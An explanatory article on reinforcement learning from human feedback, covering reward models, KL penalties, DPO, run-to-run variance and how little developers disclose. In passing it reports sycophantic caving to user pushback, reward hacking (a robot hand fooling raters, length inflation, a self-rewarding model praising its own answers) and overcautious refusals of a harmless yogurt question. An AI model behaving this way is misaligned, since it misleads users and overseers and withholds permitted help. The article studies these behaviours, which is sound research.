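# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: why its effects on model behaviour are hard to explain and replicate

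## How human feedback trains a model, and what explaining or replicating its behaviour would take

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can choose between two answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) uses the name for methods that combine three processes: collecting the judgements, training a second model to imitate them, and training the language model to score well with that second model. The finished language model contains no readable record of the judgements, which makes it hard to find out later why a chatbot flatters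 its users or overuses a particular word.

### From raw text to a chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT model, in the order that most later accounts follow. To illustrate them, suppose a user types, "I water my cactus every day and it has gone soft. Should I water it more?"

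Training begins with a base model, a network that has only been trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Given the cactus question, it may well continue with three more questions, as if from a gardening forum, because such a text could plausibly continue that way. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a real example. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia.

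Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People, or now often other models, write example answers, and the model learns to predict them token by token. After SFT, the model answers the cactus question and then stops, though its answer may still be bad.

The developer samples two answers to the prompt from the fine-tuned model. Answer A reads: "No. Daily watering has probably rotted the roots. Let the soil dry out." Answer B reads: "It's lovely that you care so much! Softness can mean thirst, so try a little more water." A rater chooses A. The preference data records the prompt, both answers and the choice, but usually not the reason for it. The rater may know about cacti, dislike gushing, or just prefer the shorter answer at the end of a long shift. *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a 2022 walkthrough from Hugging Face, argues for collecting comparisons instead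 of scores out of ten because people's standards differ, which makes their scores noisy and inconsistent from person to person.

The reward model learns from these comparisons. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. Training pushes A's score above B's, and does the same across many thousands of pairs. If A scores 1.4 and B scores 0.3, only the difference of 1.1 is meaningful. The reward model also scores answers no rater saw, whether about cacti or mortgages, using whatever features of the text happened to go with winning. If brisk answers won most of the comparisons, a brisk answer may score highly even where briskness doesn't help.

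Reinforcement learning starts only after this. The model being trained, called the policy, writes new answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers, like A, more likely and low-scoring answers, like B, less likely. No person reads these new answers. The score normally applies to the whole answer, so every word in a high-scoring answer gets some of the credit, including words that had nothing to do with the rater's choice.

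If training only maximises the reward model's score, the policy can drift towards any text that scores highly, which Hugging Face warns can include gibberish. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the supervised model it started as. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another.) A number called beta sets the penalty's weight. With beta at 0.1, a score of 1.4 from a policy that has moved 4 units counts as 1.0. A smaller beta lets the policy move further from the supervised model to get a higher score, so two teams with identical comparisons but different betas can end up with noticeably different chatbots.

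In practice, developers repeat this process. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which developers revise the preference data, safety policies and reward models. Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2.

### Other methods, and why "due to RLHF" is often a loose claim

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on the pair in which A is the preferred answer, widening the gap between the probabilities of A and B relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy generates no new answers during training.

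With AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest known large-scale version, a model uses a written principle to choose between two answers. Later systems give the model a checklist for each prompt.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces judgement with an automated check. A program runs the model's code, or compares its final number with an answer key, and the result is the reward. This suits mathematics and programming, but not tasks such as breaking bad news kindly, which have no answer key.

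Current post-training, meaning everything after the base model, combines these methods in different ways. Lambert describes how the recipes have grown. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million supervised examples, then about a million preference pairs, then a small RLVR run. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 starts with worked solutions, goes through large-scale RLVR, returns to supervised fine-tuning on some 800,000 samples, and finishes with training that uses both answer keys and preference reward models. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists and distilling them into one model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten specialists. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that people training models for checkable reasoning and agent work often skip preference training.

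All of this makes it hard to attribute a model's behaviour to RLHF. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how much RLHF causes it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues could measure sycophancy after separate training stages because the Allen Institute publishes the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of its Olmo models. They asked Olmo 3 7B 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then pushed back with lines such as "That's wrong!" The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after the next stage.

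That next stage was DPO, which used no reward model or reinforcement learning, and hardly any of the labels came from human raters. In nearly half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. In most of the others, GPT-4.1 picked the preferred answer. Attributing the change to RLHF would therefore misidentify both the source of the labels and the algorithm.

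### What would count as an explanation

Suppose the finished chatbot tells our user to stop watering, and someone asks why. The model itself might answer that a soft stem suggests rot. An engineer with access to the weights might trace which internal signals led from "soft" and "every day" to "No". A third answer might be that raters had preferred blunt corrections in several thousand comparisons. Only the third is a training explanation, an account of which data or reward signal produced the behaviour. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make much the same distinction between asking why a model did X on input Y and asking why it developed the behaviour at all. They find that most work on the internals of models describes computations without explaining how they arose.

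The three accounts can differ even for simple addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the rough size of the result, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. Tracing the computation does not test this guess about training.

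*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces a self-explanation through a further computation, run after the answer already exists, and that nothing guarantees the explanation reflects what produced the answer. Explanations can still help predict a model's behaviour, however. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed other AI models one answer from a model, such as a diagnosis of heart disease, and had them predict its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. Across 18 models, the explanations provided between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in these predictions. About 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

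So a model's stated reasons are useful evidence about what it will do next, but much poorer evidence about its training, which that experiment did not test. A chatbot that says it gives short answers because its raters preferred them may only be repeating what people have written about chatbots.

The convincing way to test an explanation of what training did is to change the suspected cause and train again. Blank and colleagues did this with the Qwen pairs by swapping the labels, so that the tiny model's answers counted as the preferred ones, while keeping the prompts and texts the same. The trained model gave in 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% of the time with the swapped ones.

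Even here, one can ask either what would typically happen to a model retrained without certain examples, or how those examples affected this particular model, given its actual training run and the order of the data. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse these two questions.

### Rerunning, retraining and retesting

"Replicate" can also mean several things. The least demanding is rerunning a test on the same model, which requires the same weights, or a service that still offers them, and the same test settings. Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, so even an identical rerun may give a different score. Lambert reports figures from the Olmo 3 team, who ran each of their benchmarks three times on 14 models. Scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on MMLU, a broad benchmark, and about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions,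 so a one-point change on GPQA is not evidence that the model changed.

Retraining means building the model again from its published recipe. This requires the data, the code and the settings, but the result also depends partly on chance. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model three times to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. On 20 test prompts, the three models produced the code word 100%, 40% and 70% of the time. This is one small experiment with an artificial behaviour, but a team that got 40% where the original paper had 100% would naturally suspect that the recipe was missing a detail, even though it was complete.

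Selecting the best of several training runs adds a bias to the random variation between them. Lambert advises developers to train with several seeds and keep the strongest result, which is sensible if the aim is a good model. But the released model's performance is then partly due to luck, and a single retraining with a new seed will tend to fall short of it.

Retesting means checking whether a finding about one model holds in another, which requires only the test and a second model. Blank and colleagues gave their pushback test to the official checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, which had also gone through DPO. Caving fell slightly at that stage, so DPO does not always make models cave. But when the team trained the supervised Tülu checkpoint on answers from the two Qwen models, the rate of caving more than doubled, as it had in Olmo, which shows that the data caused the increase.

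### What developers withhold, and what training itself obscures

Some of the difficulty comes from secrecy. Lambert notes that developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Outsiders cannot retrain ChatGPT or Claude, and often cannot tell which of the methods above contributed to a given behaviour. Casper and colleagues called for companies to disclose their RLHF methods so that others could audit them, and disclosure would deal with this part of the problem.

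Access to a model's weights and training data would not fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic, which has both for its own models, writes that the strategies they learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The same difficulty arises with Olmo 3, whose training data anyone can download. Blank and colleagues searched its DPO data for conversations in which a model gives way to a mistaken user. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. Of these, 11 contained a factual correction by the user, and in none did the model abandon a right answer for a wrong one. The team then used an attribution method to rank training examples by their likely contribution to the behaviour, and removed up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked, but this barely changed how often the model gave way. Each pair of responses looked harmless on its own, and the tendency seems to have come from a slight difference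 between the two sources of the responses, repeated across the whole dataset.

Nautiyal made the search easier by introducing a known cause: early in training, some answers containing the code word earned a bonus. Standard attribution methods compare each answer's gradient, the change it makes to the model's weights, with the change that would produce the behaviour. They did far better than chance at identifying the training steps responsible. A control that ranked steps only by the size of the change, ignoring the behaviour, also did far better than chance, and on two of the three runs it matched or beat the best standard method. Rankings of individual answers were no more consistent, and changed from run to run.

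Leaving data out and retraining worked better. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, Nautiyal removed the boosted answers and the behaviour dropped by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers at random had no effect. This kind of experiment requires a hypothesis about which data caused the behaviour and enough money for another training run. Blank and colleagues had both, thanks to the open data, and could identify the two models whose answers taught Olmo to give in, but not the specific examples responsible.

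## Why a trained model does not reveal the feedback that shaped it

Such searches are hard even with open data, partly because RLHF discards information. It reduces a rater's reasons to one choice and many raters' choices to one score, and the training algorithm then applies that score to answers nobody has rated. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert writes that the biggest question about RLHF is what the training gives a model, and that this is "still hard to answer".

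### What a choice leaves out

The record of the cactus comparison doesn't show whether the rater thought both answers were good or both useless, and such records often don't show how close the decision was.

Raters' choices also depend on who they are and what the developer asked them to look for. ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, and Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the exact cause was unclear. OpenAI had selected raters for agreement with its own researchers' judgements. Roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. The instructions to raters could have contributed too, but Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the wording of such instructions affects a model. Any of these influences would appear in the data only as more choices going one way.

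Raters sometimes can't see what they need to judge. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged from two-dimensional images whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned instead to move between the viewer and the object. On screen this looked much like grasping, so the raters rewarded it, and nothing in the record of their choices would reveal the mistake.

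### From choices to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Here z is the gap between two scores, so equal scores give 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The cactus scores of 1.4 and 0.3 differ by 1.1, which predicts that 75% of raters would choose A. The logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)), converts a probability P back into a gap in scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

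The formula has a single r, however many raters there were. If 52 out of 100 raters prefer A, all 100 may have been nearly indifferent, or 52 experienced growers may always want the blunt answer while 48 anxious beginners always want the gentle one. The score gap is 0.08 in either case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward model can predict unseen choices accurately overall and still fail systematically for a minority of raters.

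Because only differences count, the comparisons don't fix the level of the scores. Developers could add 5 to the score of every answer to the cactus question, and a different amount for every other prompt, without changing any predicted choice. If x is the prompt and y the answer, r(x,y) and r(x,y) + C(x) fit any set of comparisons equally well, whatever C(x) is. Developers therefore set the level by convention. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, mention earlier work that shifts the scores so that they average zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, use a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. They needed the penalty to combine several reward models by taking the median score, which is meaningless if each model has its own level.

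In Go, the rules determine who has won, which provides a reward for training. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that conversation has no such reward, so developers have to infer one from human data. Anyone who wants to explain the finished chatbot from the outside also has to infer the reward, this time from the chatbot's behaviour.

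### What the policy shows about the score

Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards a high average score, minus beta times its KL divergence from the starting model. For this objective, Rafailov and colleagues give the best possible policy as an exact formula. Write start(y|x) for the probability that the supervised model gives answer y to prompt x. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average, over the policy's own answers, of

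r(x,y) − β log( policy(y|x) / start(y|x) )

Now give each answer a weight, start(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β), and let Z(x) be the sum of all the weights. Dividing the weights by Z(x) makes them add up to 1, so they form a set of probabilities. A little algebra turns the objective into β log Z(x), minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and those probabilities. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence can't be negative, and is zero only when the two match. The best policy is therefore

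policy(y|x) = start(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by an exponential of its score, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1.

The formula shows that an investigator cannot fully recover the scores or beta from the model's behaviour. Adding C(x) to every score multiplies all the weights for that prompt by the same number, which the rescaling removes. So the policy does not show whether raters thought cactus answers were good in general. Beta appears only in the ratio r/β, so doubling both beta and every score gives exactly the same model. If the starting model is unavailable, as it usually is for commercial chatbots, the investigator cannot recover even the ratio. A policy that gives A nine times as often as B may have learned this from the reward, or the starting model may already have done it.

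A researcher with both checkpoints is in a better position. Rearranging the formula gives

r(x,y)/β = log( policy(y|x) / start(y|x) ) + log Z(x)

and for two answers to the same prompt the Z terms cancel. Comparing how much more likely each answer became therefore gives the gap in their scores, divided by beta. DPO relies on the same relation, which is why Rafailov and colleagues describe the language model as "secretly a reward model". That is a real advantage of open checkpoints, although it recovers only the score and none of the reasons or disagreements behind it.

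Not knowing beta matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a 52 to 48 split gave a score gap of 0.08. The table shows how often the best policy would give A and B if the supervised model gave them equally often.

| Beta | A's odds against B multiply by | How often the policy gives A when it gives one of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 83% |
| 0.02 | 55 | 98% |

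With beta at 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split. Smaller values exaggerate it, because dividing the gap by beta raises the raters' odds to the power of 1/beta. If 80 raters out of 100 prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1, and with beta at 0.1 the multiplier is 4 to the power of 10, or about a million. The other 20 raters would almost never see the kind of answer they wanted.

Very different opinions can therefore lead to the same chatbot. The formula predicts that a model will give A 98% of the time if 52% of raters prefer A and beta is 0.02, if about 60% prefer A and beta is 0.1, or if 98% prefer A and beta is 1. An investigator needs the preference data or the training settings to tell a near tie from a near consensus.

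Researchers do use small values of beta in practice. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used 0.04 as its standard setting and 0.12 as a deliberately strong penalty, and found that larger values hindered training. If the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a 52 to 48 preference would multiply the odds of the preferred response by 7.4 at the standard setting and by 1.9 at the stronger one. Raters' slight liking for a particular word, which researchers have tried to measure, would grow in the same way.

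Real training stops short of this optimum because it runs for a limited number of steps, learns only from answers that the policy produces, and adjusts one set of weights for all prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues note that longer training can find a policy that scores higher at the same distance from the starting point. The multiplier of 55 therefore describes the optimum of the objective, and the multiplier in an actual run may be much smaller. This also weakens the calculation from two checkpoints, since its result depends partly on how far training got.

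### Scores for answers that no rater saw

The formulas assume that the reward r is known for every possible answer. In practice, the reward model has to extrapolate from a tiny fraction of answers to the rest, and reinforcement learning steers the trained model towards answers that the reward model overrates.

Length is the best-studied example. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, which contains human comparisons of long answers to questions, reinforcement learning increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length alone, the team sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the WebGPT gain remained. The figure was 27% for a dataset of synthetic conversations and 53% for technical questions from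 Stack Exchange, where the supervised model's answers were already close to the length limit.

The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting WebGPT model to its supervised starting point 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on human preferences. A preference for long answers could explain only part of this result. The length-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers from the supervised model averaged 141 tokens, but the judges preferred those only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by adding content.

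The judges liked the two models about equally, although one model's reward came from thousands of human choices and the other's contained no human preferences. Knowing that people prefer a model after RLHF is therefore little help in working out which qualities its reward model had learned.

The preference data gave little sign that the reward model would rely on length, since preferred answers were only slightly longer overall. But when the team balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that length no longer favoured either side, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing the synthetic conversations only reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.67 to 0.62.

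Those were small models from 2023, and length is now a familiar problem, but reward models still pick up the wrong features. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a case from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals a positive score, while a second reward model, not used in training, gave them a negative one. The problem did not arise with BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing is right. Presumably the first reward model had learned to reward refusal itself.

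The features a reward model learns depend partly on chance. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a small Google language model, that differed only in their random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on unseen comparisons. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% when judging summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

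The differences appeared when the team used the models to select the best of 16 answers. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers first more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue and at every model size. The seed therefore affected which answer won, although it contains no information about what people like. During reinforcement learning on the summaries, the policy's answers moved further from the training data and the reward models agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

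Reward models trained on the same preferences can differ in more than the overall level of their scores, and a difference in level alone would not affect the policy. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten reward models, trained separately on the same preferences from the same foundation model. The variance of the ten scores for a single answer ranged from 3 to 14, depending on the answer. The gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer also varied substantially from model to model, which a difference in level cannot explain. Some of the variation could still be a difference of scale, which a different beta would cancel out.

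Standard tests do not reliably identify the better reward model either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained several small language models with different reward models and measured how much each policy improved. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public test for reward models, was negatively correlated with improvement. Accuracy on the prompts used in training was a better predictor, but an outsider would need those prompts to calculate it.

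Combining several reward models corrects only some of their errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging removes the errors that the models make independently but not the ones they share. Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors in practice. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers became too brief when trained for factual accuracy and too wordy when trained for quality. Combining reward models did not prevent these problems, because the reward models all made similar mistakes. So raters may not have wanted a habit even if every reward model favours it.

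### Combined scores and recycled answers

Developers often want several things from a model, so they add several scores together to make the reward. In May 2026 the forum post *What am I if not an AI* described training models with a reward made of three grades out of 100 from another AI model. References to being an AI counted for 60% of the total, the quality of engagement for 20% and a coherent identity for 20%. The training algorithm receives only the total, which is 70 for grades of 90, 50 and 30 and also for grades of 50, 100 and 100.

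When the reward is a sum of scores, the policy leaves more undetermined than a constant for each prompt. Suppose the reward is a helpfulness score plus a harmlessness score. Raising one score and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the total unchanged, and therefore the policy too, even if the amount differs for every answer. If a model refuses the yogurt question, its harmlessness score might favour refusals or its helpfulness score might penalise advice about food, and we can't tell which from its behaviour.

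The developer can settle this by recording the scores separately during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, goes further by introducing a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. According to the paper, discussion of the subject still rests mostly on qualitative arguments. Measuring these pressures requires access to the training run.

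Tracing a behaviour to its source takes even more steps when one model's output is used to train another. The two Qwen models behind Olmo 3's caving had been through post-training of their own. Olmo's open data cannot explain why the larger Qwen model's answers differed from the smaller one's in that particular way. For that, one would have to ask Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

Transfer between models can also be unintentional. The forum post *Selection pressures on LM personas* argues that people write about provocative chatbot characters, and that this text ends up in later training data. One example is "Sydney", the notorious persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which people have elicited from Meta's Llama models. Another is Jabberwacky, a 1990s chatbot that Llama 3.1 405B Base sometimes imitates unprompted. These are anecdotes, but they show why a model's behaviour need not come from the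 feedback its own developer collected.

A small fault can grow when a company reuses its own models' outputs in training, and OpenAI has described such reuse for GPT-5. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn mathematics from questions they write themselves. The share of invalid questions rose from round to round, and a filter that kept only questions with consistent answers raised it further. Someone who saw only the final dataset could easily mistake the filter for a safeguard.

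### Sixty runs from one model

Even complete knowledge of the reward would not account for the effect of chance. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with two billion parameters, 60 times. Every run started from the same weights and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most prompts were about the model itself, including its welfare and the risks of AI, and others posed moral dilemmas.

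At each of 600 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of four prompts and rated every answer from 0 to 9. In half of the runs, the follow-up question asked only what reward the model would give its response. In the other half, the question told the model that it was in training and could "use this chance to shape" itself. Neither version gave criteria for the rating. The rating served as the reward, and training favoured answers that scored higher than the others for the same prompt.

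Before training, the model always said that it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, and denied having feelings. Its behaviour then diverged across the 60 training runs, with claimed identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Some trained models expressed love for the universe or loyalty to the Party, and one run ended in incoherent strings of hyphenated words. Another learned to say that its answer was "complete and well-structured" and deserved full marks. Many claimed to have feelings, but Zhong found that many had also begun to answer yes to almost any question. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately.

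The experiment shows that the starting model, the prompts, their order and the reward rule do not always determine the outcome. Thirty runs shared all of these, as well as the wording of the follow-up question, and still diverged.

It is much weaker evidence about human feedback, because the training used none. The model rated its own answers as it trained, so its standards could shift along with them. A run that happened to drift towards talk of cosmic love might also have begun to rate such talk more highly. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a similar loop in reasoning, where a confidently wrong model rewards its own mistake and so reinforces it. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, and it pushes every run in roughly the same direction.

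Qwen's ratings also contained little information from the start. When Zhong asked the untrained model the plain grading question, only 71 of its 248 replies gave a single number, and 42 of those were 9s. Human raters disagree with one another, but their choices usually depend more on the answers they are judging.

An external grader may reduce the divergence but does not always remove it. *What am I if not an AI* used such a grader, and a Mistral model became much the same person in every run, usually Catholic and an American immigrant or the child of immigrants. A Llama model became someone different each time, though always an outdoorsy, working-class American. The result evidently depends on the starting model as well as the grader. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a possible reason: a model learns to simulate many characters from its original text,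 and post-training brings out and refines one of them. If several characters would satisfy the reward about equally well, chance may decide between them. Neither set of runs tests this explanation.

More conventional training also varies from run to run, and how much depends on what is measured. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each. On its measure of how much behaviour depends on the reasoning, the accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The faithfulness runs scored higher on average, but a team that used only the third seed would have concluded the opposite.

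Average benchmark scores can vary much less between training runs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) repeated its preference training with five seeds, and the overall score had a standard deviation of about 0.003. Its reward models varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.011 overall and 0.072 on a measure of fine distinctions between answers. Stable averages suggest that a model of similar quality can be retrained, but they are less useful for investigating one habit, because two models can get the same score while differing in tone, in what they refuse or in what they say about themselves. A closer test for human feedback would repeat the reinforcement learning with many seeds, using one fixed reward model trained on people's choices, and compare what the resulting chatbots write.

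## What developers publish about post-training: InstructGPT, recent system cards and Olmo 3

Running that test requires such a reward model and the checkpoint where reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither for their current chatbots. They do publish system cards, which accompany new models and mostly report safety tests. OpenAI wrote far more about its raters in the 2022 InstructGPT paper than in the training section of its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra. The Allen Institute documents Olmo 3 much more fully than either company documents its models, but it used hardly any human judgements to train Olmo 3.

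The table compares the three kinds of disclosure. For the closed models, it covers only the sections of the cards that deal with training.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | GPT-6 Astra and recent Claude models (2026) | Olmo 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters and their instructions | About 40 contractors, with demographics and excerpts from the instructions | No numbers or instructions | Hardly any human raters; names of the models that wrote or chose answers |
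| Preference data | Amounts and sources, but not the data | No | Yes |
| Reward model | Size and training method, but not the weights | No | None in the preference stage, which used DPO |
| Reward signals and their weights | One reward model, a KL penalty and a term for ordinary text | Reinforcement learning, without the rewards | Method and data for the reinforcement learning |
| Beta and other settings | Yes | No | Yes |
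| Training code | No | No | Yes |
| Checkpoints between stages | No | No | Yes |

### InstructGPT's raters, rankings and settings

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how well candidates handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. Most prompts came from customers of OpenAI's commercial service, and more than 96% of the dataset was in English. For most of the project, customers had to join a waitlist, whose first members were OpenAI employees. An outsider who knows this could reasonably suspect the makeup of the training data if the model handles marketing emails better than questions in Tagalog.

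The instructions given to raters can help explain a model's behaviour more than the raters' backgrounds do. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts. Raters may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference. An outsider could hardly have arrived at this explanation without knowing the instructions. Testing it would also require the preference data, which OpenAI did not publish.

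InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so anyone who had seen only the evaluation instructions would have misjudged what the training rewarded. Raters could also ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers' replies were instructions too, but the paper does not reproduce them.

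Raters for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's dataset would yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Someone planning a similar model can use these figures to budget for data, but not to find out what the model learned from the comparisons.

The paper also reports that two raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, which is consistent with very different sets of opinions. If every comparison were equally close, about 84% of raters would have preferred the more popular answer each time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. But the raters could equally have been unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. The individual comparisons would rarely show which is right, because most were labelled by only one contractor each to save money, so OpenAI had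 no data on disagreement to publish for them.

Ouyang and colleagues set beta to 0.02, the smallest value in the earlier table of score gaps. At that value, even a near tie among raters becomes a near certainty at the optimum. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the policy with 175 billion, because training a larger one could be unstable. They chose the final supervised model by its reward-model score, so the raters' preferences had already influenced the model before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning they also mixed in training on ordinary text, to limit the drop in scores on standard benchmarks. The usual three-step description of RLHF omits these last two choices, so someone who followed it would train a different model.

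The main obstacle to retraining InstructGPT was that OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3, its base model, along with the customers' prompts and the raters' rankings. Computation was a smaller obstacle, since the reinforcement learning for the largest model took about 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. Outsiders later misidentified which of OpenAI's models the method had produced.

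### Two paragraphs on GPT-6 Astra's training

The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the model learned in two short paragraphs. They mention diverse datasets, a filter that reduces personal information, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to think before it answers. They do not mention raters, preference data or a reward model. Nine months earlier, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) had at least listed data from "human trainers and researchers". The Astra card has 28 pages on how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning.

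Other parts of the card, including a section on values training, explain some behaviour directly. For example, Astra declines romantic roleplay with users it believes to be under 18 because OpenAI trained it to. Other explanations are harder to check. OpenAI reports that the success rate of the model's defences against malicious instructions hidden in outside content, such as web pages, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and links the improvement to training against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. That is plausible, but OpenAI also changed the pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning, and comparing two finished models cannot separate the effects of the three changes.

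Anthropic is similarly brief. In June 2026, it described the data for Claude Mythos 5 as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. In the Claude Opus 5 card, the sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy all start on the same page. The May 2025 card for Claude 4 listed preference selection among the crowd workers' tasks but did not include the number of workers or what they were told to prefer. The newest card, from November 2026, seems to have changed little. In a long review of it, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between its training section and those of earlier cards.

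System cards are more useful for retesting because they describe many behaviours that outsiders can look for in other models. Comparing scores across cards is riskier. OpenAI warns that older scores are often not directly comparable with newer ones because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. It also corrected some of Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

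### What Olmo 3's files make possible

The Allen Institute's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), has separate sections on supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Each stage has its own dataset in a collection called Dolci, and the appendices give more detail on the data and training. Anyone can download the datasets, code and checkpoints.

With the preference data, Blank and colleagues could swap the labels on the Qwen pairs and train again, an experiment that testing a finished chatbot could not replace. Code helps in a smaller way, by providing details that written recipes tend to skip, such as what happens to an answer that reaches the length limit.

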